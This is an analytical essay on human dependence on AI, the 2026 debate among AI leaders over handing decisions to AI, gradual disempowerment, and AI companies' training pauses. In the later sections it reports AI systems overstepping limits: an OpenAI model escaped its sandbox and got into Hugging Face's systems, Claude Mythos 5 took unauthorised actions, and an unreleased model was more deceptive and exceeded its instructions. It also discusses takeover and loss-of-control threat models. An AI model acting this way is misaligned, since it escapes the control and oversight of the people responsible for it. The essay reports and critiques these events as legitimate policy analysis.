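Kant, Tocqueville and Pettit are mainly concerned with what a powerful helper might do to adults who can run their own lives. Alasdair MacIntyre thought that moral philosophers who start with such adults leave out much of human life. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he observed that everyone begins as a helpless infant, most people who grow old need a great deal of help again, and illness or injury can come at any time in between. Philosophers had mentioned sick and disabled people mainly as possible objects of kindness, as if they themselves and their readers belonged to a separate, healthy group.

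MacIntyre's central argument is that people become independent thinkers by depending on others, and that they never entirely stop depending on them. Parents and teachers spend years on a child, without knowing what they will get in return, and this is how she learns to stand back from her desires and ask whether they are good. As an adult she still needs friends who will correct her when she deceives herself. MacIntyre considered it a virtue to receive help gracefully and a fault to pretend to need none. He criticised Aristotle for admiring the great-souled man, who is ashamed to accept favours.

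The American philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and will need care all her life. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argued that theories of justice designed for independent equals fail people like Sesha and those who care for them, most of whom are women. She based a principle on the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Society, she held, similarly owes support to people who give care as well as to those who receive it.

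A carer may have enormous power over a person like Sesha, but Kittay did not think this inequality wrong in itself. In her view, it becomes domination when the carer uses the power illegitimately, against the interests of the person who depends on her. She disagrees with Pettit, who thinks a person can dominate another without using their power. Kittay's definition fits family life better, since it would be odd to call a devoted mother her daughter's master. Pettit's fits better where the helper's character is uncertain or might change, because people then need protection before any abuse happens.

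The disagreement has little practical effect for most human carers, because people on either side can welcome courts, inspectors and watchful relatives. It matters more with a superintelligence that nobody could restrain. A follower of Pettit has to object to such a system from the start, while a follower of Kittay would first want to know how it treats people.

MacIntyre's argument gives AI companies only a partial defence, however. He admired a network of giving and receiving, in which people who need care now have cared for others in the past or will do so later. A machine that supplied everything and needed nothing would be outside this network. People could still look after each other, and might have more time for it, but they would have fewer occasions to do so if the machine also provided better care. MacIntyre also wanted care to help people think for themselves as far as they are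 able. Tocqueville expected the same of a good parent, and criticised a power that discouraged people from thinking for themselves.

### A pensioner, a patient, a ward, a passenger and a pet

These definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular cases. The fifth case below comes from a comparison of future humans to Labradors by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla.

| Case | Who can withdraw the help? | Is there an alternative? | Does she (or it) have a say? |
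|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner with a legal right to payment | The legislature, by changing the law; no official can do it at will | Savings or family, if she has them | She can vote and go to court |
| Dialysis patient | The clinic or whoever pays for it, within their legal and medical duties | Perhaps another clinic or a transplant | She can refuse treatment or complain, but cannot do without it |
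| Adult under a kind guardian | The guardian from day to day; a court can appoint another | None, unless a court restores her rights | Very little |
| Airline passenger | The crew, who would suffer the consequences too | Many before boarding, none in the air | She chooses the flight but does not control it |
| Well-kept pet | The owner, within the limits of animal welfare law | None that it could arrange | None |

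The pensioner may depend on the state for every meal, but no official dominates her. She passes what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which Sparrow describes as free citizens being able to look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping. But she is only as secure as the enforcement of her right. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post that gives his own views and not OpenAI's, opens with the American founder James Madison asking whether "parchment barriers" are enough to contain power. A legal right against a superintelligence would raise this question sharply, because someone would have to be able to enforce it.

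The dialysis patient has the most urgent need of the five. She depends on a machine to meet it, but she isn't wronged by that, because her kidneys failed and nobody arranged for her to need a clinic. If the clinic's owner could turn her away for criticising him, he would dominate her, even though her illness and the machine would be the same.

Guardianship of an adult resembles Kant's paternal government on a small scale. If the adult can manage her own affairs, the guardianship wrongs her however kind the guardian is. If dementia has taken that ability away, guardianship may be the best arrangement available. Kittay would then look at how the guardian uses the power, and MacIntyre would want someone to speak for her when others make decisions that affect her. The court matters in either case because it can replace a bad guardian.

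An airline passenger gives up control to people with more skill than she has, and loses nothing by it. This supports the case for turning some decisions over to AI, because it shows that deferring to expertise isn't always submission. But she chose the flight, it will be over in a few hours, and the pilots want to land safely as much as she does. If she had to live on the plane, she would reasonably want a say in where it went.

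The comparison between people and pets predates Musk. Sparrow quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". Musk brought up Labradors in an interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Siegel's *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’* shows that the interview was in the news by March 2015. In the recording, StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he says superintelligence may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and that people would be lucky to live like pet Labradors. He meant this as a warning, and according to Mills he has recently repeated the comparison. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak was more cheerful about the prospect, and Luck quotes him as saying that people want to be "the family pet".

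Sparrow's claim that to be a pet is to be enslaved is more convincing about people than about dogs. Most people do not think that keeping a dog wrongs it. A dog cannot plan a career or argue about the rules of the house, so its owner does not deprive it of either. People can do both, and would still be able to if AI became more intelligent than they are. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it.

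A pet's contentment is also weak evidence that its situation would suit a person. Siegel notes that Tyson imagined computers breeding docile humans and eliminating violent ones, much as people produced friendly dogs. In the same interview Musk worried that a machine told to maximise human happiness might inject people with dopamine. The machine would have made the people in either scenario happy, so their happiness could not show that they had been right to accept its care. Companies that cite satisfied users as evidence face a milder form of this problem, since a product can shape what its users want.

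### What is objectionable in the future Altman described

Altman described people as dependents of AI systems that look after them, but this description omits most of what would determine whether their lives were acceptable. Needing a great deal of help does not make a life unacceptable, and neither does getting that help from a machine or from someone far more capable, as the examples of the patient and the passenger show. It is also not degrading to receive unearned support, as children and people like Kittay's daughter do.

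A future in which AI looks after people becomes objectionable if the provider can withdraw help at will and the people who need it have no alternative and no effective way to object. Any one of these conditions may be tolerable on its own. A person can be secure without an alternative if she has a right she can enforce, or without a say if she can easily leave. When all three conditions hold, her only protection is the provider's kindness, just as the subjects Kant described had only their ruler's.

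Care that weakens people's judgement is also objectionable because people might keep their votes, their legal rights and a choice of providers, but gradually become unable to use them well. This would be easy to overlook, because everyone might be comfortable while it happened.

It also matters who has the power to withdraw the help. If an AI had escaped human control, people could not enforce any right against it. If the AI remained under control, whoever controlled it, perhaps a government or a company like OpenAI, would have that power. Altman's statements that people should stay in charge address the first danger but not the second, because a person could still lose her income if a company's managers changed their minds.

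## Why rejecting a handover to AI may not prevent dependence

Refusing to hand power to AI is not enough to keep humans in charge. A society could hand over major decisions deliberately, for example if a parliament voted to let an AI system set the national budget. It could also become dependent gradually, if hospitals, employers and ministries each adopted AI for sensible reasons until hardly anyone could do the work without it. This could happen without anyone voting for it, even if politicians opposed a handover the whole time.

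AI leaders argued mostly about choice in November 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that Altman presented control as something people should not willingly give away, while Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that they would be able to exercise it. People can keep a right but lose the ability to use it, and losing that ability is what would make them dependent on AI.

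### The argument for letting AI decide

Amodei's February remark about turning life-critical decisions over to AI became part of a public row on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. As Mills describes the thinking of Amodei and others, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases, say, or preventing disasters, it becomes irrational and perhaps unethical to refuse to let it decide. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

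1. In some life-critical decisions, AI will make fewer fatal mistakes than the best people.
2. People will have good evidence of this, such as accident statistics.
3. When one decision-maker demonstrably saves more lives than another, people should let it decide, unless they would lose something more important by doing so.
4. In these decisions, they would not lose anything more important.
5. Therefore, people should let AI make these decisions.

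Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which fit the premises unusually well. Nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a crash, the statistics cover a great many similar journeys, and the passenger still picks the destination. The comparison works less well when people disagree about the aim. An AI might predict the effects of a tax better than any minister, but voters want different things from taxes, and a record of accurate predictions can't settle which of those aims to choose. Mills also mentions protecting people from harming themselves. Kant would have said that people protected in this way lose something important even if the AI is right.

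Amodei accepts that the fourth premise is often false, because he expects people to want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The argument linked to him therefore applies to some decisions, not to government as a whole.

Some of Amodei's other remarks go beyond driving. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps using values derived from people. Altman rejected a very similar future in his early November post. Mills also reports that Amodei thought democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, and that he expected AI systems to lead scientific research and give orders to the humans involved. In these remarks, Amodei describes what might happen or become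 necessary, which is weaker than recommending it.

Readers can check Amodei's public remarks, but not what Mills writes about Anthropic's employees. Mills attributes the claim that some employees had reached a consensus to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and does not say how many employees agreed. The article also cites an old product-vision slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". One slide is not enough to show how seriously anyone at Anthropic took the phrase. Anthropic replied that Amodei has argued for human control in many public remarks. It also said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That addresses whether Claude would resist people who overruled it, but not how often people should want to overrule it.

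Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, arguing that faster decisions would not justify taking self-government away from people. Castro also reports that Axios stood by its article.

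Amodei's main complaint was that Axios had blurred letting AI govern society with letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the first "a terrible idea" but had a mixed view of the second. He thought such automation would save many lives, but that AI systems might need limits on building their successors, and that companies might have to slow or stop some deployments so that people could adapt to losing jobs. *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that people may want to keep doing some things AI does better in order to understand and control what matters to them.

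Governing and completing tasks are easy to tell apart at the extremes, but decisions such as who gets a hospital bed or a disability benefit fall in between. Each one is a task, and together they make up a large part of what a government does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Deciding who gets what in an economy is governing by most definitions, and his readers can't tell whether he still thinks AI might do that.

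### What Wang, Ball and Teslo replied

Wang had published his essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*, on X three days before the Axios article. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Wang's complaint about "lazy thinking" in the industry, meaning the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and the only remaining problem is building it safely. Wang wrote that society should not accept a handover. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he had the same doubt about a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

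Wang disputes the assumption that somebody will build such a system whatever anyone else does, not the comparison with self-driving cars. That assumption makes a handover look like the only option left. If people can avoid building the system, they don't have to decide whether to obey it.

Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, responded by calling on elected officials to stop the AI labs. Wang then pointed to what Meta had done, including Mark Zuckerberg's call for all labs to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and customers instead of to self-improving AI. That shift might well delay a system that nobody could control. But it would also put more AI into offices, schools and homes, which could hasten the gradual handover that happens as people come to depend on it.

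Dean Ball of OpenAI also attacked a sense of inevitability. The title of his *The Silent Consensus* (2026) refers to an expectation in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He adapted it from an October lecture at Harvard and published it on 18 November as his own view, not OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in the lecture that people in the industry share this expectation because it feels inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good. He told Mills that some do think it is good.

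Ball argued that believers in the consensus had overestimated how fast AI would displace people. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair criticism of their timing, but it doesn't rule out displacement later, since employers can take years to reorganise around a new technology. Ball also conceded that he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". In that case people would lose control through competition, even if they had refused to hand it over.

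Teslo uses the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI. People would live on in comfort in a civilisation they no longer steered. These people closely resemble the dependents in Altman's remark at the Semafor conference. Teslo discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who, on Teslo's reading, would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned, and cannot see when most of humanity would have consented.

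The doubt about evidence is a good objection to the second premise. A car's safety record is informative because the next journey will be much like earlier ones. A permanent handover of government to AI would have no earlier trials to learn from, and people might be unable to reverse it if they had misjudged the AI.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a reply to Amodei, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) also writes about consent. Lovely argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build a technology that replaces human labour, and that nobody has voted on this. Lovely also notes that Amodei told CBS in September that joint oversight by democratic governments "would be the work of years", but has written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If Amodei is right about both, the institutions he wants to keep in charge may not be ready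 when people need them.

### Whether fear of a backlash explains the replies

Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing decisions to AI, because they fear it feeds a public and political backlash. They have some grounds for this fear, since in the same week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

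A leader who fears a backlash has a reason to reject a handover in public whether or not he objects to one, so his rejection is weak evidence of what he believes. It is not evidence that he is lying, since people often sincerely hold opinions that suit them. An executive who thinks a rival's ideas are wrong will naturally be annoyed when those ideas damage the whole industry's reputation. Mills does not name the frustrated leaders, so readers can't tell whether Altman or Wang is one of them.

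Amodei probably meant it when he told the public that AI should take over life-critical decisions, because saying so was unlikely to make him popular. His denial was more convenient for him, since he made it less than a week after Anthropic listed its shares, on a day when they fell below their offer price.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. According to Constantin, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. Amodei was applying the counterfactual test to his competitors and would gain if the public believed they had failed it, but outsiders can partly check the accusation by comparing the companies' products, including Anthropic's. Castro reports that Amodei said all the AI companies are building products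 that automate increasingly complex work.

### How people could lose control without choosing to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose their influence even if AI improved steadily, no system seized power and everyone followed ordinary incentives. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people's work and thought, and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

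In the economy, businesses and people need each other. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of the country's income for over a century. A café sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and they can pay mostly because employers need their work.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to obey him, and they may refuse to fire on their neighbours.

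Culture, in the broad sense of beliefs, customs and art, has needed people to pass it on. A harmful ideology could spread, but one that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could replace human thought in nearly all tasks, including those people would otherwise move to. A company that required a person to approve every decision would then be slower and more expensive than its competitors. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning a skill that they expected AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would give employers another reason to use AI. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so people might mistake the early stages for success.

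The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, perhaps living on investments or a state income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is closer to the fear Altman described.

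Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution tries to correct an unhealthy one, as when governments regulate markets, it can just move the problem. Suppose that AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government's payments, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can take less notice of their people. The pensioner with a legal right to her payment would still have that right and her vote, but both would protect her less if the state no longer needed people like her.

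Influence can also spread from one institution to another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favour it and advertise to make it more acceptable, as tobacco companies once did for cigarettes. People who get their news, advice and companionship from AI may find it harder to organise against those companies. If they do organise, a government with automated surveillance and police could stop a protest before it became a threat. People might also no longer know what to protest about. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5, 10 or 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

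### Objections to the theory of drift

Many people first respond that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues agree, but say this is because economies and states have always needed people. If so, the past is a poor guide to a time when they no longer do. The weakness of this answer is that most historical evidence then can't test the theory. No known society has been able to do without people, so nobody knows how badly such a society would treat them.

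Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of the theory, and not all of them support it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Democracies also look after many people who will never work again, partly because voters think it right and expect to grow old themselves. So strong institutions and moral habits may long outlast the economic need for people. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and a fully automated state would not.

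*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in such theories, identifies a shared assumption, explicit or implicit, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But building better AI takes large investments, a steady supply of chips and electricity, and customers who can pay. If mass unemployment caused a financial crisis or a revolt, AI development might stall, giving people a chance to change course. Drift would then be less smooth than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, though a society in crisis might also turn to AI faster.

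Others doubt it will happen so quickly. According to EconoTimes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun responded to Wang that current systems still fail at many routine tasks that people, even children, can do, and cited weaknesses in self-driving and robotics. Like Ball's point about unemployment, this is a reason to expect more time, but it does little to reassure office workers, since their jobs don't involve robots.

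A more practical disagreement is about the remedy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same scenario as a chain of events in which AI becomes more capable, employers use it widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. It classes the risk as unintentional and as arising from many systems. Since there is no single culprit to stop, it concludes that much of the intervention has to come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people whose needs are met by a state that doesn't need them are safe only while that state remains well disposed towards them. Both could be right, because an income would keep people alive but still leave them dependent.

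### An office that could not take its decisions back

Drift can happen even when every decision is reasonable. Suppose an office decides 10,000 disability benefit claims a year. Its staff get 5% of them wrong, while an AI system would get 2% wrong. The office lets the AI decide, so 300 more people a year get the right decision. The staff keep their legal power to overrule it.

After some years without practice, the staff would get 12% of cases wrong. The office could still take the decisions back, but doing so would now lower accuracy by 10 percentage points instead of 3. That would mean 1,000 additional wrong decisions a year instead of 300, even though the AI has not improved or resisted anyone and no law has changed.

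The office could have kept its staff in practice by leaving some cases to them. Suppose a tenth of the cases would be enough:

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions in a normal year | Wrong decisions in a year when staff decide everything |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything; staff still in practice | 200 | 500 |
| AI decides everything; staff out of practice | 200 | 1,200 |
| Staff decide a tenth of cases and stay in practice | 230 | 500 |

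Practice adds 30 wrong decisions a year but prevents 700 in any year when the staff have to take over, perhaps because the AI develops a serious fault or its supplier triples the price. Practice therefore reduces the total number of wrong decisions if the staff have to take over more often than about once in 24 years.

A manager might still find it hard to defend leaving some cases to the staff. The 30 people are real claimants who would have received the right decision from the AI, whereas the emergency may never come. In a hospital, some people in their position might die. The argument for letting AI decide in life-critical cases is most persuasive here, and a manager who applied it to one case at a time would never leave any to the staff. A manager who applied it to the whole system over 30 years might keep the staff in practice for safety. Amodei could agree, since he has made the point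 that people may want to go on doing things AI does better.

Keeping staff in practice also adds more errors as AI improves. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, leaving a tenth of the cases to staff would add 40 wrong decisions a year instead of 30. A second AI system from another supplier would be a cheaper backup and would end the office's dependence on one company, but the office would still depend on AI.

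### What opposing drift would require of a company

A company can avoid a deliberate handover by refusing to build a system meant to govern people. It can't avoid contributing to drift this way, because it has to sell something and almost any useful product contributes a little. But it could help its customers remain able to manage without it. For the benefit office, it might supply software that by default sends a tenth of the cases to staff, hides the AI's answer until they have decided, and shows them afterwards how well they did. Customers could turn these features off, but most people leave default settings alone.

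The company could also measure dependence on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, along with the role of AI in courts and policymaking. The company could ask its larger customers how often their staff overrule its systems and whether they have ever tried working without those systems for a week, and publish the results.

Anthropic could begin with its own staff, since it is well placed to find out whether its engineers could still maintain its code without Claude. The Straits Times reports that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's codebase by September and was speeding up work on the next model. Amodei has said that AI systems may need limits when they build other AI systems.

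The safeguards that companies usually discuss would not help the benefit office. Microsoft, according to EconoTimes, is drafting a code that would forbid AI systems to resist shutdown or evade oversight. The office's AI would comply fully, and staff could switch it off at any moment, but they would then make 1,000 more mistakes a year. The limits on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed on 30 November would not apply either, because a system that gets 2% of benefit claims wrong is not superintelligent. Ball's small team at OpenAI is working on something closer to the problem. Ball gave it the goal of working out how free societies could be restructured to preserve people's rights and agency. So far this is a research question, and an answer would still have to change what OpenAI sells.

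Competition makes dependence harder to prevent. Kulveit and colleagues warn that measures to preserve human influence usually sacrifice some of AI's benefits, so people will try to get round them, and that such measures work poorly unless most countries adopt them. The researchers regard limits on AI's influence mainly as stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence. A company that made its customers pay for practice would probably lose some of them to a rival that didn't. It would therefore need rules that bound its competitors too, such as a requirement that every hospital employ enough doctors who can work without AI. Lobbying for such a rule would be a costly signal, because the rule would reduce the company's own sales.

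## What AI companies have decided about pace and limits

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed work on their strongest models in the second half of 2026. Critics who claim that stated concern never shapes a company's decisions have to explain why the companies did this. The four questions, about timing, cost, alternatives and aim, have different answers for different decisions.

Government-imposed delays don't show whether AI leaders act on their concerns, because obeying an order reveals nothing about a company's own worries. In July Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had been restricting frontier models for two months. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

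### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July an OpenAI system escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment in which researchers test a model, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman told Fortune this was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's preparedness framework.

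The evidence about Astra makes the pause a better sign that OpenAI takes its own framework seriously. Almost any company would investigate after its software had broken into another firm. But OpenAI had set the "Critical" threshold in advance, and it could have dismissed the evidence as too preliminary. The pause was short and partial, though, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September.

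Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In the case Robinson described when he resigned, two and a half hours passed between the alarm and the shutdown. The new system shortens only the time between the order and the shutdown, and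 most of those two and a half hours may have passed before anyone gave an order.

The model's escape is a better explanation for the September pause than a shortage of chips, because a company that only wanted chips would have had no reason to cut its training systems off from the internet before resuming. A shortage could also have played a part, since pausing a training run frees chips for paying customers. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity, and that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Fear of lawsuits and regulators, which even an indifferent company would have felt, may have contributed too.

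### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was also more deceptive.

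This may have cost OpenAI more than either pause, because a finished model can earn money at once, while pausing a training run only delays income that is months away. The loss was still limited, because OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and customers waited only weeks for a better successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

Holding the model back also had benefits for OpenAI. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same choice. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, when a reputation for caution was more useful than usual. Both points make it harder to say that OpenAI would have released the model if it had not been concerned, though neither shows that the concern was insincere.

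On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The guidelines are less demanding than the rule Altman had proposed to the United Nations, which required a strong safety case before any training. They say developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, but they call full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and say these are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Altman had therefore told governments and other companies to meet a standard that OpenAI could not yet meet. There is nothing wrong with that if the standard is right, but under a strict reading of his rule, OpenAI should not have resumed training three days later.

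### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Smaller-scale research would continue. He also said that Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until it had better filters against misuse. Landymore notes that he described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to any security incident. Unlike all the pauses above, this delay was not forced by an emergency.

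Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. In the commitment quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic says that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human understanding or involvement, and each generation speeds up the next. He wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

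Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September essay on pacing to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. After reading the new commitment, he wrote that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

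Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly accepts this. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that are hard to see from outside.

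Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The price had been volatile since the company's listing, so the rise may have had other causes. But if investors did like the delay, the situation resembles the invented case in which the reward for pausing is so large that even an insincere company would pause.

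Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, had raised a related suspicion in September, pointing out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company in the lead may well gain from a joint slowdown, because its rivals lose time to catch up. But that motive does not explain a delay Anthropic imposed on itself alone, which gives rivals a chance to close the gap.

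### How six weeks of delay can become three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate how much Anthropic's decisions would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone them by 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

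The figures differ mainly because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Its staff can keep testing new methods with existing models and use what they learn when the run starts in January. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given during those 42 days.

That loss can be small, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the new model would make research 12% faster. If it arrives 42 days late, the company loses 42 × 0.12, or about 5 days of progress at the present pace. If research moves twice as fast by the time dangerous capabilities are near, the company makes up those 5 days in 2.5 days, which is 6% of the original delay. If Anthropic had instead stopped all its research for six weeks, its own dangerous capabilities would have come roughly six weeks later.

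The 42 days are still the relevant figure for protecting the model against theft and improving its alignment, which Amodei wanted time to do. His staff will have at least six more weeks for this work before that particular model exists. For someone who wants society to have longer to prepare, the relevant figure is the 2 to 3 days, from which hospitals and schools gain almost nothing.

The 14-day wait sounds like a smaller limit but has a larger effect, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about 2 weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 4 weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the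 latest forecasting model from Lifland's group to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

In September Amodei had written that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that Anthropic's own wait would provide about a tenth of a year, and the wait Amodei wants to make compulsory about a third of a year. Lifland welcomes the experiment, partly as practice, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. All these estimates come from one family of models with wide uncertainty, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The conclusion that a one-off training delay has much less effect than a repeated wait is more reliable,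 because it follows from how the two measures work.

### Letting outsiders look

Both companies have also begun to give outside assessors access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

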